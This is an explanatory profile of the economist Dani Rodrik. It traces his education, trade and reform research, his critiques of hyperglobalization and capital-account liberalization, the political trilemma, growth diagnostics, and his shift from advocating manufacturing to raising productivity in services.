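# Dani Rodrik: from trade economist to advocate of good jobs

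## Education, early research and academic posts

Dani Rodrik (born in Istanbul in 1957) is a Turkish economist and the Ford Foundation Professor of International Political Economy at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard University's graduate school of public policy. He studies why some countries grow rich while others stay poor, and how foreign trade affects the people within them. He became widely known in 1997 for a short book, *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?*, in which he warned that open world markets could strain the societies that joined them. He now works on good jobs, meaning jobs that give workers, especially those without a university degree, a middle-class living, security and a path to advance.

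Rodrik's career is worth following because he criticized mainstream economics using its own mathematics, which made him hard to dismiss, and because he has changed his mind in public. After years of urging poor countries to build factories, he wrote in a 2026 column for Social Europe that he had become a "manufacturing skeptic reluctantly", because the evidence had turned against the idea.

### A pen factory behind a tariff

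Rodrik's father, who never finished middle school, made ballpoint pens in Istanbul. A tariff, which is a tax on imported goods, protected his firm as it grew. For example, if a foreign pen sells for 10 lira and a Turkish factory cannot make one for less than 13, the factory closes without a tariff. A 50 percent tariff raises the price of the foreign pen to 15 lira, so the factory can charge 14 and stay in business. Its workers keep their jobs, but buyers pay 4 lira more for each pen.

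Turkey, like many countries in the 1970s, used such taxes to pursue growth through import substitution, a strategy of protecting domestic industry with tariffs so that local goods replace imports. The pen company earned enough that the family could afford to send Rodrik to an American university. He has called himself "the product of import substitution", Loungani (2016) reports in *Rebel with a Cause*, a profile for the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

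The prevailing view in economics when Rodrik was a student was that protection made firms like his father's inefficient and that poor countries should open up to trade. Rodrik knew from home that much of the Turkish middle class would not have existed without some protection, and he traces his unorthodox views on development to that experience, according to *Dani Rodrik profiled by Marina Bolotnikova*, an article for Harvard's alumni magazine. One family's rise cannot settle whether protection benefited Turkey as a whole, since the family's customers paid for part of it. But it gave him a reason to distrust the general rule against protection and to ask when it holds.

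### From engineering to economics

Rodrik went to Robert College, an American private school in Istanbul, and applied to Harvard to study electrical engineering, unaware that Harvard did not offer it as a major. By his own account, he was admitted because one member of the admissions committee argued for him over the strenuous objections of others. He arrived in 1975 and soon dropped engineering. Harvard's main library had books on the early Turkish republic that he could not have found in Turkey, where school had taught him history as lists to memorize, such as the five reasons why the Ottoman empire collapsed. He switched to political science, which Harvard calls government, and added economics at the urging of his father, who still hoped he would get a business degree. His August 2026 curriculum vitae lists a bachelor's degree in government and economics, summa cum laude, in 1979 (Rodrik,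 2026).

In his undergraduate thesis, Rodrik examined why peasants in the 1950s supported a radical revolution in Egypt but became a conservative force in Turkey. He attributed the difference to how farming had become commercial. In Egypt, the buying and selling of land left many absentee landlords and a mass of landless peasants who had strong reason to oppose them. Turkish peasants kept their ties to landlords, which gave them some security. A journal published the argument in 1982. Rodrik explained the outcome by local arrangements rather than national "culture", an approach he continued to use in later work.

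Still undecided, Rodrik applied to six graduate programs across economics, business, political science and international relations. He chose a master's in public affairs at Princeton, which he finished in 1981. He also worked as a junior economist at the United Nations Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD) in Geneva, in 1980 and again in 1981–82. He told Bolotnikova that he picked UNCTAD because it was one of the few international bodies where poorer countries had the upper hand.

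Rodrik chose economics over political science after a visit to the library, where he picked up the leading journals of the two fields, the *American Political Science Review* and the *American Economic Review*. The first, he recalls in Loungani's profile, was "written in English, the other in Greek", by which he meant equations. He reasoned that a doctorate in economics would let him read both journals, while one in political science would leave him permanently unable to read the economics journal.

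Some members of Princeton's economics admissions committee doubted Rodrik's mathematics. Peter Kenen, a Princeton economist who had taught him in the master's program, persuaded them to give him a chance, and he entered in 1982, a year after he first applied. Rodrik later said he was admitted "more out of compassion than conviction". By 1986 he and Kenen had published a paper on how to measure short-term swings in exchange rates.

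Rodrik completed his doctorate in three years. Avinash Dixit, a leading trade theorist, supervised his dissertation, *Studies on the Welfare Theory of Trade and Exchange-rate Policy* (1985). "Welfare theory" here means using a model to work out whether a policy leaves people better or worse off. The dissertation was almost entirely theoretical. "The only numbers in it were the page numbers," he told the magazine of the Harvard Kennedy School. He says a mainly empirical dissertation would not have gotten anyone a job in those years. His heroes, though, were Carlos Díaz-Alejandro, who wrote on Latin America, and Albert Hirschman, who wrote on development. Both had mastered the standard tools and challenged mainstream economics from within.

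### Tariffs, subsidies and the politics of reform

At the Kennedy School from 1985, Rodrik worked on tariffs, export subsidies and the conditions that developing countries set for foreign multinationals. These were ordinary topics for a trade economist, but his treatment of government was less ordinary. Economists use a simple trade model to work out which tariff or subsidy a well-meaning planner ought to choose. In one of Rodrik's first papers, *Tariffs, Subsidies, and Welfare with Endogenous Policy* (1986), policy is "endogenous", which means that the model has to explain how high politics will set the tariff or subsidy before anyone can say which does less harm.

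*Promises, Promises* (1989) is about the credibility of reforms. If a government announces permanent tariff cuts but factory owners suspect it will reverse them, they don't invest in exporting, the reform disappoints, and a reversal becomes more likely. The paper's subtitle names a solution, signaling, in which the government takes a step that demands more sacrifice than a less committed government would accept. Turkey, which opened its economy in the 1980s, gave Rodrik a familiar case to study. He lists several papers on it from these years, including one in Turkish on how much of the country's export boom was fictitious.

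In *Resistance to Reform* (1991), the best known of Rodrik's early papers, Raquel Fernandez, then at Boston University, and Rodrik asked why governments so often fail to adopt policies that would raise a country's total income. They found that voters can reject such a policy because some of the people who would gain cannot tell beforehand that they will. This can happen even when voters are rational and do not fear risk, and no lobby opposes the policy. The usual explanation had been that the losers are few and well organized while the winners are many and scattered.

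In their example, 100 voters decide whether to cut a tariff. Sixty work in the industry it protects, and forty work in an export industry. The voters know how many people would gain or lose, and by how much. The forty export workers would each gain 0.2 units of income, as would twenty protected workers who would move into exporting. The other forty protected workers would each lose 0.2. The country would gain 4 units overall, and if each voter also knew his or her own fate, the cut would pass by sixty votes to forty.

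But none of the sixty knows who the lucky twenty are. Each faces one chance in three of gaining 0.2 and two chances in three of losing 0.2, so each expects

(1/3 × 0.2) − (2/3 × 0.2) = −0.067.

All sixty vote no. The reform fails by forty votes to sixty, although everyone knows that a majority would have ended up better off.

Ignorance can also lead voters to approve a reform that hurts most of them. In an example with ninety voters in the protected industry and ten in exports, twenty of the ninety would gain 0.3 each and seventy would lose 0.067. Because none of the ninety knows which group they will be in, each expects a small gain of about 0.015, and the reform passes unanimously. Afterwards the seventy discover that they have lost, and they can repeal the reform at the next vote. If voters reject a reform, however, they never learn who would have gained, so they keep rejecting it. Fernandez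 and Rodrik call this asymmetry status quo bias. In a fuller model they trace the ignorance to the cost of changing jobs, since a worker learns how hard the move will be only after paying for something like retraining.

They thought the mechanism explained why business opposed major trade reforms and then became their staunchest defender. Their leading cases were Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, where authoritarian governments imposed reform against the wishes of business. These cases fit the mechanism, but because reform went through in all of them, they don't show how often uncertainty stopped it elsewhere. The finding also seems to favor rulers who act without consent, which is awkward for Rodrik, who later put democracy at the center of his argument about globalization.

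The economist Antonio Ciccone (1998), in a reply also called *Resistance to Reform*, doubted that the bias is general. If a share *a* of voters gain an amount *g*, the rest lose an amount *l*, and nobody knows which group they are in, each voter expects *ag* − (1 − *a*)*l*, which is the average for the whole country. These voters approve any reform that raises total income and block only those that lower it. The 1991 example has a different result because forty voters already know that they will gain, so the other sixty must work out their own expected gain without counting those sure gains.

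Ciccone's second point is that once the tariff falls, exporting pays better than protected work, so some workers move into it even though they would have voted against the reform had they known their own costs. They then vote to keep the reform. Uncertainty can therefore help a reform to pass and to last, even in Fernandez and Rodrik's own model. The model still shows that voters who cannot foresee their own future may reject a change that would help most of them. Neither paper provides evidence of how often this happens.

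None of this early work argues for protection. Fernandez and Rodrik take the gains from trade as well known and ask why politics gets in the way. Rodrik disagreed with many colleagues about whether opening up to trade is enough. In an interview with Econ Focus, *Dani Rodrik* (2014), he called trade liberalization a good thing "on the face of it" and then described how it goes wrong. If a country's currency is overvalued, its exports are expensive abroad and imports are cheap at home. If credit and labor markets also work badly, old industries collapse when tariffs fall and no new ones replace them.

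That led him to industrial policy, in which a government steers the economy toward chosen activities through subsidies, services, training or protection. Import substitution is one version. South Korea used others in the 1960s, when its government gave favored industries very cheap credit and guaranteed to bail them out if they failed. In a 1995 paper on how South Korea and Taiwan grew rich, and in related work, Rodrik argued that both had succeeded because the state stimulated and coordinated private investment. He called the East Asian record "a judicious combination of markets and state interventions" (quoted in Parry 2015, *A Harvard Economist. A Coup Plot. A Career Forever Changed*). He and Fernandez had earlier counted the same two countries among the leading cases of trade liberalization. The two readings are compatible because a government can open its economy to exports and still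 direct investment. Rodrik was unsure how much of this the weaker states of Africa and Latin America could copy.

Rodrik also sometimes criticized industrial policy, which he was known for defending. South Africa kept high tariffs on imported cars but let manufacturers import one car tariff-free for each car they built in the country. The scheme created a local car industry and some jobs. Rodrik and his Kennedy School colleague Robert Lawrence calculated that South Africans were paying for it through much higher car prices and that the gains went mainly to BMW and Mercedes.

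### Posts and prizes

Rodrik was an assistant professor at the Kennedy School from 1985 to 1989 and an associate professor until 1992. He then spent four years at Columbia University as professor of economics and international affairs. In 1996 he returned to the Kennedy School as Rafiq Hariri Professor of International Political Economy, a chair he held until 2013. He was also a visiting scholar at two institutions whose advice he questioned, the US Federal Reserve in 1987 and the IMF in 1990, 1996 and 2004. In 1990 he advised the Polish government on foreign trade.

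From 2013 to 2015 he held a chair named after Hirschman at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research center in Princeton, New Jersey, where professors have no teaching duties. Most of his colleagues there came from other social sciences and the humanities, and some had a low opinion of economics. This prompted him to write *Economics Rules* (2015), in which he defends the discipline's models and criticizes how economists use them. He returned to the Kennedy School in July 2015 and has held the Ford Foundation chair since then. He was president of the International Economic Association from 2021 to 2023, though an older Harvard University biography, *Dani Rodrik*, still lists him in that post.

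Rodrik's main prizes are the Leontief Prize (2002), the first Albert O. Hirschman Prize of the Social Science Research Council (2007) and Spain's Princess of Asturias Award for Social Sciences (2020). He and his wife, the economist Pınar Doğan, also wrote two books in Turkish (2010 and 2014) about the forged evidence in the Sledgehammer trial. Turkish courts convicted hundreds of people in the case, including Doğan's father, of plotting a coup, and later acquitted them.

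For the academic year 2026–27 Rodrik is also a Carnegie Distinguished Fellow at Columbia. The fellows, according to Columbia University's *Distinguished Fellows*, visit its school of international and public affairs during the year, work with the faculty on policy and meet students. It takes him back to the university where, in the 1990s, he came across research suggesting that the countries most exposed to trade also had the biggest governments, the puzzle that set him on the way to *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?*

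## His case against unlimited globalization and the economists who disagreed

Most economists in the 1990s favored free trade for a reason that goes back to David Ricardo in 1817. A country gains by making what it produces relatively cheaply and buying the rest abroad, even if foreigners could make everything with less labor. When the United States makes films instead of shirts, its textile workers lose, but the film industry gains more than they lose. The winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. These economists knew that imports close factories, but they answered that new machines and domestic competitors close more. Researchers at the time attributed only a small part of the rise in wage inequality to trade.

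The case for free movement of capital is similar: savings should flow to the countries where they earn most. In 1997 the IMF wanted its members to amend its charter to let it promote the removal of controls on cross-border lending and investment. Stanley Fischer, its second-ranking official, defended the plan that September, two months after Thailand's currency had collapsed. In *Capital Account Liberalization and the Role of the IMF*, Fischer (1997) called open capital accounts "an inevitable step on the path of development" and pointed out that all the most advanced economies had them. His main argument, though, was that the benefits exceed the risks. Governments and companies could borrow more cheaply, savers could spread their risks, and foreign banks would bring better methods. He granted that investors sometimes panic and that a panic can spread to countries that did nothing to deserve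 it. But he thought most crises began as rational reactions to policy mistakes or outside shocks, and he recommended low inflation, small deficits and well-supervised banks, with gradual opening where these were missing.

### The 1997 book

Rodrik did not dispute the gains from trade. In *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?* (1997) he counted himself a mainstream economist and wrote that much of the opposition to trade rested on faulty logic. But he complained that his colleagues had studied too little of what trade does to a society, and he described three strains it causes.

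Trade weakens workers' bargaining power, because employers and highly skilled professionals can cross borders and most workers cannot. If a new safety rule costs a factory one dollar per worker per hour, an owner who has to stay will probably bear part of the cost, but one who can move production abroad can insist that workers cover it through lower wages. For the same reason, workers' pay and hours swing more when business turns bad. Twenty years later, in *Populism and the Economics of Globalization*, Rodrik (2017) reviewed the evidence on his predictions and found that studies of unstable earnings largely agreed with this one, with the least skilled workers carrying most of the added risk.

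Trade can also undercut domestic norms. Rodrik's example in 1997 was child labor in Honduras displacing workers in South Carolina. In the 2017 paper he imagined two competitors, Harry and John. Few people object if Harry drives John out of business by working harder or finding a better supplier in Germany, but many object if he does it by buying from a factory in Bangladesh that works people twelve hours a day in dangerous conditions. Harry would be breaking the law if he brought those workers to the United States and employed them on the same terms. Rodrik asked why a country that forbids this should accept the imports, which have the same effect on John. That was his answer to economists who wondered why voters resent imports more than machines. The comparison leaves out the Bangladeshi workers, who might lose their jobs if the United States blocked the goods.

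The third strain is on the welfare state. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands trade heavily and spend heavily on income support, which Rodrik saw as insurance against the risks of the world market. But governments find it harder to tax capital that owners can move abroad, so they must either tax wages more or insure people less. The later evidence is mixed. Corporate tax rates fell sharply in nearly all rich countries after the late 1980s, in some by half or more. But a survey of two decades of research, which Rodrik cites, found that the estimated effect of globalization on capital taxes can be positive or negative, depending on how researchers measure globalization.

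Rodrik warned that if governments ignored these strains, public support for open markets could erode until protectionism returned. He wanted better social insurance rather than tariffs, which he thought would "rarely be the best response".

Even so, the book alarmed free traders. Rodrik had written part of it as a visitor at the IMF, and its publisher was the Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank known for supporting globalization. Loungani reports that several members of the institute's advisory board did not want its name on what they saw as an attack on free trade. C. Fred Bergsten, the founding director, persuaded the board and replaced Rodrik's long technical title with the one that made the book famous. Rodrik told Nocera (2025), in *The Intellectual Godfathers of Protectionism*, that a well-known economist had refused to endorse the book. The economist did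 not necessarily disagree with the analysis, but objected that Rodrik was "giving ammunition to the barbarians".

### Who loses when a tariff falls

The economists' own models imply that trade creates losers. In the 2017 paper Rodrik gives a short proof, which extends a 1941 theorem by Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson. It applies whenever firms compete and the country still makes some of the good it imports. If all prices are measured in units of that good, its own price is always 1. Competition keeps this price equal to the cost of production, which consists of payments to workers, landowners and owners of capital. A tariff cut leaves the price at 1, so the weighted average of those payments cannot change, and if one rises, another must fall. The cut also makes export goods more expensive relative to imports, so the people whose payment fell can buy less of both.

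Rodrik's second, less familiar point is that the lower the tariff, the more income its removal shifts between people for each unit that the country gains. In a hypothetical example, a good costs 100 on the world market, and a tariff of 10 raises its price at home to 110. Domestic firms make 80 of the 100 units that customers buy, and the other 20 are imported. When the government removes the tariff, domestic output falls to 75 and purchases rise to 105.

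Producers receive 10 less per unit on an average of 77.5 units, so they lose 775. Consumers save 10 per unit on an average of 102.5 units, so they gain 1,025. The state loses revenue of 10 on each of the 20 imported units, or 200. The country gains 1,025 − 775 − 200 = 50. The right-hand column shows the results for a tariff of only 5, with the same supply and demand.

| | Removing a tariff of 10 | Removing a tariff of 5 |
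|---|---|---|
| Producers lose | 775 | 381.25 |
| Consumers gain | 1,025 | 518.75 |
| The state loses | 200 | 125 |
| The country gains | 50 | 12.5 |
| Producers' loss per unit of national gain | 15.5 | 30.5 |

Removing a tariff that is half as high costs producers roughly half as much, but the national gain is only a quarter as large because it depends on the square of the tariff. In Rodrik's simulation, the percentage fall in low-skilled wages is about 5 times the percentage rise in national income when a country removes a 40 percent tariff, 22 times at 10 percent and 77 times at 3 percent. The total loss is smaller at low tariffs, but removing them mostly moves money from some citizens to others. Rodrik thinks this may be one reason trade deals became more contentious as tariffs fell.

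The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 fits the pattern, since US tariffs on Mexican goods were already low. One study estimated the total US gain at 0.08 percent. Another, by Shushanik Hakobyan and John McLaren, found that wages of high-school dropouts in the most affected places grew 8 percentage points less over the 1990s than those of similar workers elsewhere.

The winners from trade could still have compensated the losers, but Rodrik argues that they have little reason to once a trade agreement passes, because they no longer need the losers' consent. The United States attached help for displaced workers to almost every agreement it signed. A 2012 evaluation of its main program found that participants ended up worse off than similar workers who had stayed out. European countries did better with general welfare states, which help people regardless of why they lost their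 jobs.

The strongest evidence for Rodrik's warning came from China's rise as an exporter. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared US local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. Manufacturing employment fell 4.5 percent more in areas heavily exposed to Chinese imports than in lightly exposed ones, and the damage to wages and employment was still there a decade later. Economists had expected people to move or find other work. Hanson (2026) writes in *Righting Globalization's Wrongs* that they missed how factories cluster in particular towns, that laid-off workers do not regain their old earnings, and that few less-educated workers move away.

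A political backlash followed too. Later studies found that US districts exposed to import competition elected more extreme politicians, and that British regions with more Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union. How much of the backlash is due to trade remains disputed. Studies that Rodrik cites attribute to imports only 10 to 13 percent of the manufacturing jobs the United States lost in the 2000s, and the political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart trace populism mainly to cultural change. Rodrik replies that economic losses create the discontent, while politicians decide whether to direct it at immigrants or at banks. His account is hard to refute because it can fit a cultural backlash as well as an economic one.

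### Capital controls

Rodrik later admitted that his 1997 book had missed the crisis then building in financial markets. He addressed the omission within months in *Who Needs Capital-Account Convertibility?* (Rodrik 1998), a reply to the IMF's plan. In it he described an imaginary planet that runs on widgets. Countries there receive far too many widgets for a few years and binge on them, then lose their supply through no fault of their own. He wrote that no one asked for advice would begin by abolishing every control on the widget trade.

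The widgets stood for foreign loans. Five Asian economies had taken in $93 billion of private capital in 1996 and lost $12 billion in 1997, a reversal worth more than a tenth of their combined national income. Rodrik knew of no change in their economies large enough to explain it. Indonesia, Thailand and South Korea suffered most, and they had the largest short-term debts relative to their reserves or exports. Fischer had cited Indonesia as a country that opened its capital account early and successfully.

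Rodrik also compared almost 100 countries over the years 1975 to 1989. After allowing for income, schooling, region and the quality of government, he found no sign that countries with open capital accounts grew faster, invested more or had lower inflation. Strong public institutions made no difference to the result, although Fischer's case for careful opening implied that they should. The test was crude because it treated all capital controls alike, so it could not show whether a particular kind, such as Chile's deposit requirement on short-term loans, does any good. Rodrik accepted this and said that controls were not necessarily the answer either, but he argued that the IMF had no evidence for requiring countries to remove them.

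On this subject, the IMF moved most of the way toward Rodrik's position. Loungani reports that a major 2006 study co-written by Kenneth Rogoff, a former IMF chief economist, found little evidence that countries performed better after opening up. In 2017, Loungani and two other IMF economists examined 224 cases of opening and found that workers' share of income fell and inequality rose. Economists still generally favor long-term investment such as foreign-owned factories. The remaining argument is about which controls work and when, and Rodrik (2015) asked for "case-by-case, hardheaded pragmatism".

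### The trilemma

Economists already knew that a country cannot have a fixed exchange rate, free capital movement and its own monetary policy all at once. In *How Far Will International Economic Integration Go?* (2000), Rodrik proposed a political counterpart, which he developed in *The Globalization Paradox* (2011). His trilemma holds that a country can have at most two of deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democratic politics. He later used the term hyperglobalization for integration pushed so far that it overrides domestic rules and policies.

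Rodrik argues that borders hinder trade even without tariffs. An exporter may be unable to enforce a contract in a foreign court and has to meet foreign rules on safety, banking or labeling. One study found 20 times as much trade between two Canadian provinces as between a province and an equally distant US state, though later work found a smaller gap. To integrate completely, countries would have to remove the differences between their laws. Each government could adopt whatever rules suit world markets, but then its voters would no longer decide them. Or a world government accountable to the world's voters could write common rules, but then countries would no longer be sovereign. A nation that wants to write its own laws democratically therefore has to accept some barriers to trade.

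Argentina in the 1990s chose integration and sovereignty. It opened its markets, privatized state firms and put the approval of foreign investors first. In 2001 its government broke its commitments to pensioners, public employees and bank depositors to avoid missing a payment to foreign creditors. Riots that December forced out the economy minister and then the president. In *Feasible Globalizations*, Rodrik (2002) concluded that when the interests of foreign creditors and voters conflict in a democracy, the creditors eventually lose. But Argentina had also tied its peso to the dollar, so its collapse illustrates the older monetary trilemma at least as well as Rodrik's.

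The United States combines economic integration with democracy. Its states share one market because they gave up much of their sovereignty to a federal government, and the most heated political battles moved to the federal level. The European Union has moved partway toward this arrangement.

Rodrik's example of combining national sovereignty with democracy is the Bretton Woods system, the economic order the Western allies designed in 1944. Governments lowered tariffs on manufactured goods but controlled capital flows and largely left farming and textiles out of trade agreements. This let Western Europe build welfare states and Japan protect its farmers and small shops.

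Rodrik has changed his mind about which pair to choose. In 2000 he bet that world federalism would arrive within a hundred years or so and called it the option he liked best. Two years later he described it as "pie in the sky" and recommended a new version of Bretton Woods. He has since also defended the nation-state on principle, telling Bolotnikova that it "creates reciprocal obligations that don't exist across national borders".

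The main objection came from the *Financial Times* writer Martin Sandbu, who argued that a democracy negotiating rules with other countries is exercising self-determination, just as a person signing a contract is. The economist Brad DeLong, who set out the exchange in Equitable Growth's *Must-read* (2016), leaned toward Sandbu's view. A trade agreement closes some options to a country and opens others, because its partners bind themselves too, and DeLong thought that whether the bargain was worth it depended on the details.

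Rodrik answered that a rule is not democratic just because an elected government signed it. Parliaments often vote on trade agreements as a whole, with little debate, and a narrow elite can use them to lock in what it wants. He also conceded that moderate integration leaves countries plenty of room and that the constraint binds only in extreme cases such as the eurozone. This concession weakens the trilemma as a law. He had written in 2000 that the world was nowhere near full integration, and short of it a country can have a good deal of all three. For most decisions the trilemma is a warning about trade-offs, and DeLong's question about details still needs an answer.

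### Growth and the Washington Consensus

Supporters of openness could also point to several cross-country studies in which open economies grew faster. In a 2001 critique, Francisco Rodríguez and Rodrik argued that the measures of openness in these studies often captured something else. For example, one influential index classed a country as closed if its currency sold on the black market far below the official rate, usually a sign of wider economic trouble. Rodríguez and Rodrik did not claim that protection speeds up growth.

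David Dollar and Aart Kraay of the World Bank reported that developing countries they called "globalizers" had grown faster than the rest. Rodrik objected that their main examples, China, India and Vietnam, were among the most protected economies in the world, and that China had begun to grow a decade or two before it freed its trade. This counts against the idea that opening to trade is the way to start growth, but it doesn't rule out that trade helped to sustain it. Economists still dispute the size of that effect.

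His wider target was the Washington Consensus, a list of market-oriented reforms that John Williamson drew up in 1989 and that international bodies were said to urge on developing countries. Rodrik collected his criticisms in *One Economics, Many Recipes* (2007), where he argued that growth spurts usually follow one or a few changes, which differ from place to place. Mauritius, for example, set up a zone for export factories, while China let farm households sell part of their crop at market prices and kept the old planned prices for the rest. These unusual policies worked, but a list of successes cannot show how often similar experiments failed.

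He turned the criticism into a method, growth diagnostics, with Ricardo Hausmann and Andrés Velasco. A government using it looks for the one or two obstacles that hold back investment most, instead of working through a long list of reforms. It might first ask whether firms have good projects but cannot finance them. If so, it would expect to see high interest rates and any new savings quickly turning into investment. If not, the problem is the projects themselves, and the government tries to find out whether poor roads, a lack of skills, insecure property rights or something else makes them unprofitable.

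In El Salvador, the three economists concluded that the problem was a lack of new businesses to replace cotton, coffee and sugar, which had declined, rather than a lack of savings. They advised the government to center its strategy on encouraging new ventures. The IMF and the World Bank have both used the method. IMF staff who applied it to Tunisia in 2016 found a different problem, a lack of access to finance.

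Rodrik told Loungani that the Washington Consensus was "essentially dead". The IMF has not given up all of it. In a review of Rodrik's latest book, the IMF (2025) accepted that advice must fit local conditions but objected that some truths hold everywhere, such as that lasting budget deficits and overvalued currencies cause trouble. Rodrik agrees about currencies, since he had long blamed overvaluation for failed trade reforms.

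### Trump's tariffs and global rules

Donald Trump's election in 2016 seemed to confirm Rodrik's warnings about globalization. In *Straight Talk on Trade* (2017), he argued that economists had helped the populists by hiding the costs of trade from the public. Nocera counts him among the "intellectual godfathers" of protectionism, but Rodrik opposes the tariffs Trump has imposed since returning to office in 2025.

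In *How To Respond To Chinese Imports*, Rodrik (2025) separates three worries that he thinks politicians confuse: national security, innovation and jobs. He accepts trade barriers for national security, but only on a narrow set of sensitive goods. To protect innovation, he prefers subsidies and public investment in advanced industries, with tariffs as a temporary measure at best. He thinks import barriers are useless for protecting jobs. Manufacturing's share of US employment kept falling through nearly a decade of tariffs and subsidies, and China itself has lost tens of millions of factory jobs while dominating world markets. Hanson, whose research did much to establish the harm from Chinese imports, agrees that recent US tariffs have done little to restore jobs or earnings in the regions those imports hurt. Rodrik continued the criticism in a July 2026 column, "The US as the World's Robber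 Baron".

He does not want to answer Trump by restoring the old push for global rules. Rodrik (2021), in *Putting Global Governance in Its Place*, argues that the classic case for such rules covers two situations. One is a global commons such as the climate, where each country is tempted to leave the effort to others. The other is a "beggar-thy-neighbor" policy, by which a country gains at others' expense, as when the main producer of a mineral restricts exports to drive up the price. Many other policies also affect foreigners, including domestic regulations and social programs. Stiglitz and Rodrik (2024), in *Rethinking Global Governance*, consider it impractical and undesirable for international rules to police them all. (Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, had also opposed the IMF's plan for capital accounts.)

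The IMF's review of his 2025 book, *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World*, questions this view because Rodrik reasons mainly from the United States and China, and what suits two such large economies may not suit smaller ones.

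## From manufacturing to good jobs, technology and AI

For much of the time that Rodrik warned about world markets, he also urged poor countries to build factories, many of which would have to export. He saw no conflict in this, since South Korea and Taiwan had grown rich by exporting manufactured goods while their governments steered investment. He turned to technology and labor after his own research suggested that this route was closing, partly because modern factories need few workers.

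### The case for factories

His best evidence for manufacturing was *Unconditional Convergence in Manufacturing* (2013). Poor countries as a whole do not reliably catch up with rich ones. Those that do usually also have good schools, policies and institutions. Rodrik asked whether the same was true of individual manufacturing industries. Using United Nations data on output per worker in 118 countries, he compared each industry's growth over a decade with its productivity at the start, and made no allowance for how well the country was run. In simplified form, his main estimate was

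annual growth = constant − 0.029 × ln(starting productivity).

The minus sign means industries grow faster the further behind they start. For example, an industry with a tenth of the leader's productivity would grow about 6.7 percentage points a year faster than the leader (0.029 × ln(10)). After ten years it would have almost a fifth of the leader's productivity.

Factories seemed to catch up with those in richer countries, even where governance was bad. Rodrik argued that too few people worked in factories for whole economies to catch up too. But the data mostly covered formal businesses and missed the small workshops where many poor people make things, a gap that became important later.

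In a talk reported on the blog of the University of Manchester's Global Development Institute, Rodrik compared manufacturing to an escalator. Manufacturing could take in masses of unskilled workers and make them productive under many different policies. Because its products can be exported, it could also keep growing when customers at home were poor.

In a 2011 column, "The Manufacturing Imperative", Rodrik used India as a warning. The country had excelled at software and call centers, but most Indians lacked the education to work in them. *The Widget Illusion*, a reply to the column, countered that although policy mistakes had held back Indian manufacturing, the country did better than anyone who thought industry essential to growth would have predicted.

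Rodrik (2014), in *Can services drive developing country growth?*, was still "skeptical that a services-led model can deliver rapid growth and good jobs". By then he also doubted that manufacturing could continue to do so, which left poor countries with the slow work of improving education and institutions.

### Factories with fewer jobs

As a country grows richer, manufacturing's share of its workers usually rises and then falls. Rodrik (2015), in *Premature Deindustrialization*, used data on 42 countries going back to around 1950 and found that the peak had become lower and now came much earlier, a pattern he called premature deindustrialization. Manufacturing employment peaked in Britain, Sweden and Italy when income per person was around $14,000 in 1990 dollars. In India and many African countries it seems to have peaked at around $700. Latin America suffered most from premature deindustrialization,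 while Asian countries and successful exporters of manufactures largely escaped it.

Rodrik blamed both technology and trade. Machines replaced workers in rich countries, where output held up well. The same machines, together with competition from China, lowered the world price of manufactured goods. A small country that opened its market had to accept the lower price even if its own factories had not become more efficient, so it lost output as well as jobs. The exception for Asia suggests that the path had narrowed but had not closed for everyone.

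Uri Dadush, an economist then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, accepted in *Deindustrialisation and Development* (2015) that manufacturing was losing importance but disputed Rodrik's view that it had to lead growth. He thought countries could sustain high growth without relying mainly on factories. Rodrik later came to largely share this view.

Evidence from individual firms helped change his mind. In *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle* (2021), Xinshen Diao, Mia Ellis, Margaret McMillan and Rodrik followed manufacturers in Tanzania from 2008 to 2016 and in Ethiopia from 1996 to 2017. The larger firms became more productive but added few jobs. Small firms hired many people, but their productivity did not grow. The economists suggested that large firms hired so few people because they used the machine-heavy methods now standard worldwide, even though labor in both countries is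 cheap.

In *New Technologies, Global Value Chains, and Developing Economies* (2018), Rodrik offered an explanation for why a firm in a poor country would buy expensive machines instead of hiring cheap workers. A global value chain splits production among firms in several countries, so a part made in Ethiopia has to fit a product assembled elsewhere. Foreign buyers demand a precision and consistency that hand labor often cannot provide. New technology also favors skilled workers, whom poor countries lack. Global value chains bring modern methods to the firms that join them, but Rodrik judged that the disadvantages for jobs and trade may have outweighed the benefits so far.

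In the 2026 Social Europe column about his change of mind, Rodrik recalled a Harvard conference where an African policymaker praised "The Manufacturing Imperative" and pointed out that it contradicted what Rodrik was now saying. Rodrik agreed that it did. He still considers broad industrialization desirable but no longer thinks it feasible for most countries. Mexico borders the United States, and its manufactured exports have grown more than tenfold since NAFTA began in 1994, yet its overall productivity has been declining. Even in Vietnam, he wrote, manufacturing employment and productivity now move in opposite directions.

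To support the argument, he estimated that of two billion workers in the developing world, about 1.5 billion do work that requires no university education and is not exposed to trade or offshoring. They include subsistence farmers, street vendors and shop and restaurant workers. Even if factories hired 100 million of them, 1.4 billion would remain. The estimate is rough, but factories could employ most of these people only if it were off by hundreds of millions.

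### Can services take over?

Rodrik now wants governments to raise productivity in labor-absorbing services, which employ many workers without degrees and mostly sell locally. Economists have traditionally been pessimistic about productivity growth in such work. A haircut takes about as long as it did fifty years ago, but a barber's pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so haircuts become more expensive.

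In *Services Now Outpace Manufacturing as the Engine of Development*, Rodrik (2026) argues that this is no longer true of many services. US output per hour grew by 2.9 percent a year in retail and 3 percent in food service between 2000 and 2024, compared with 0.2 percent in manufacturing. At those rates, productivity roughly doubled in shops and restaurants and rose by about 5 percent in factories. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, economists at the University of Chicago, attribute much of the change to firms that used digital technology and better organization to expand into local markets that smaller, less efficient businesses had served.

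For poor countries, he relies mainly on research by Tianyu Fan, Michael Peters and Fabrizio Zilibotti, who found that local consumer services such as shops and restaurants did much to raise living standards in India. In 2011 he had used India to show the limits of services, though he was then thinking of software and call centers. But the three economists also found that the gains went disproportionately to richer people in cities, which weakens the case for these services as a route out of poverty.

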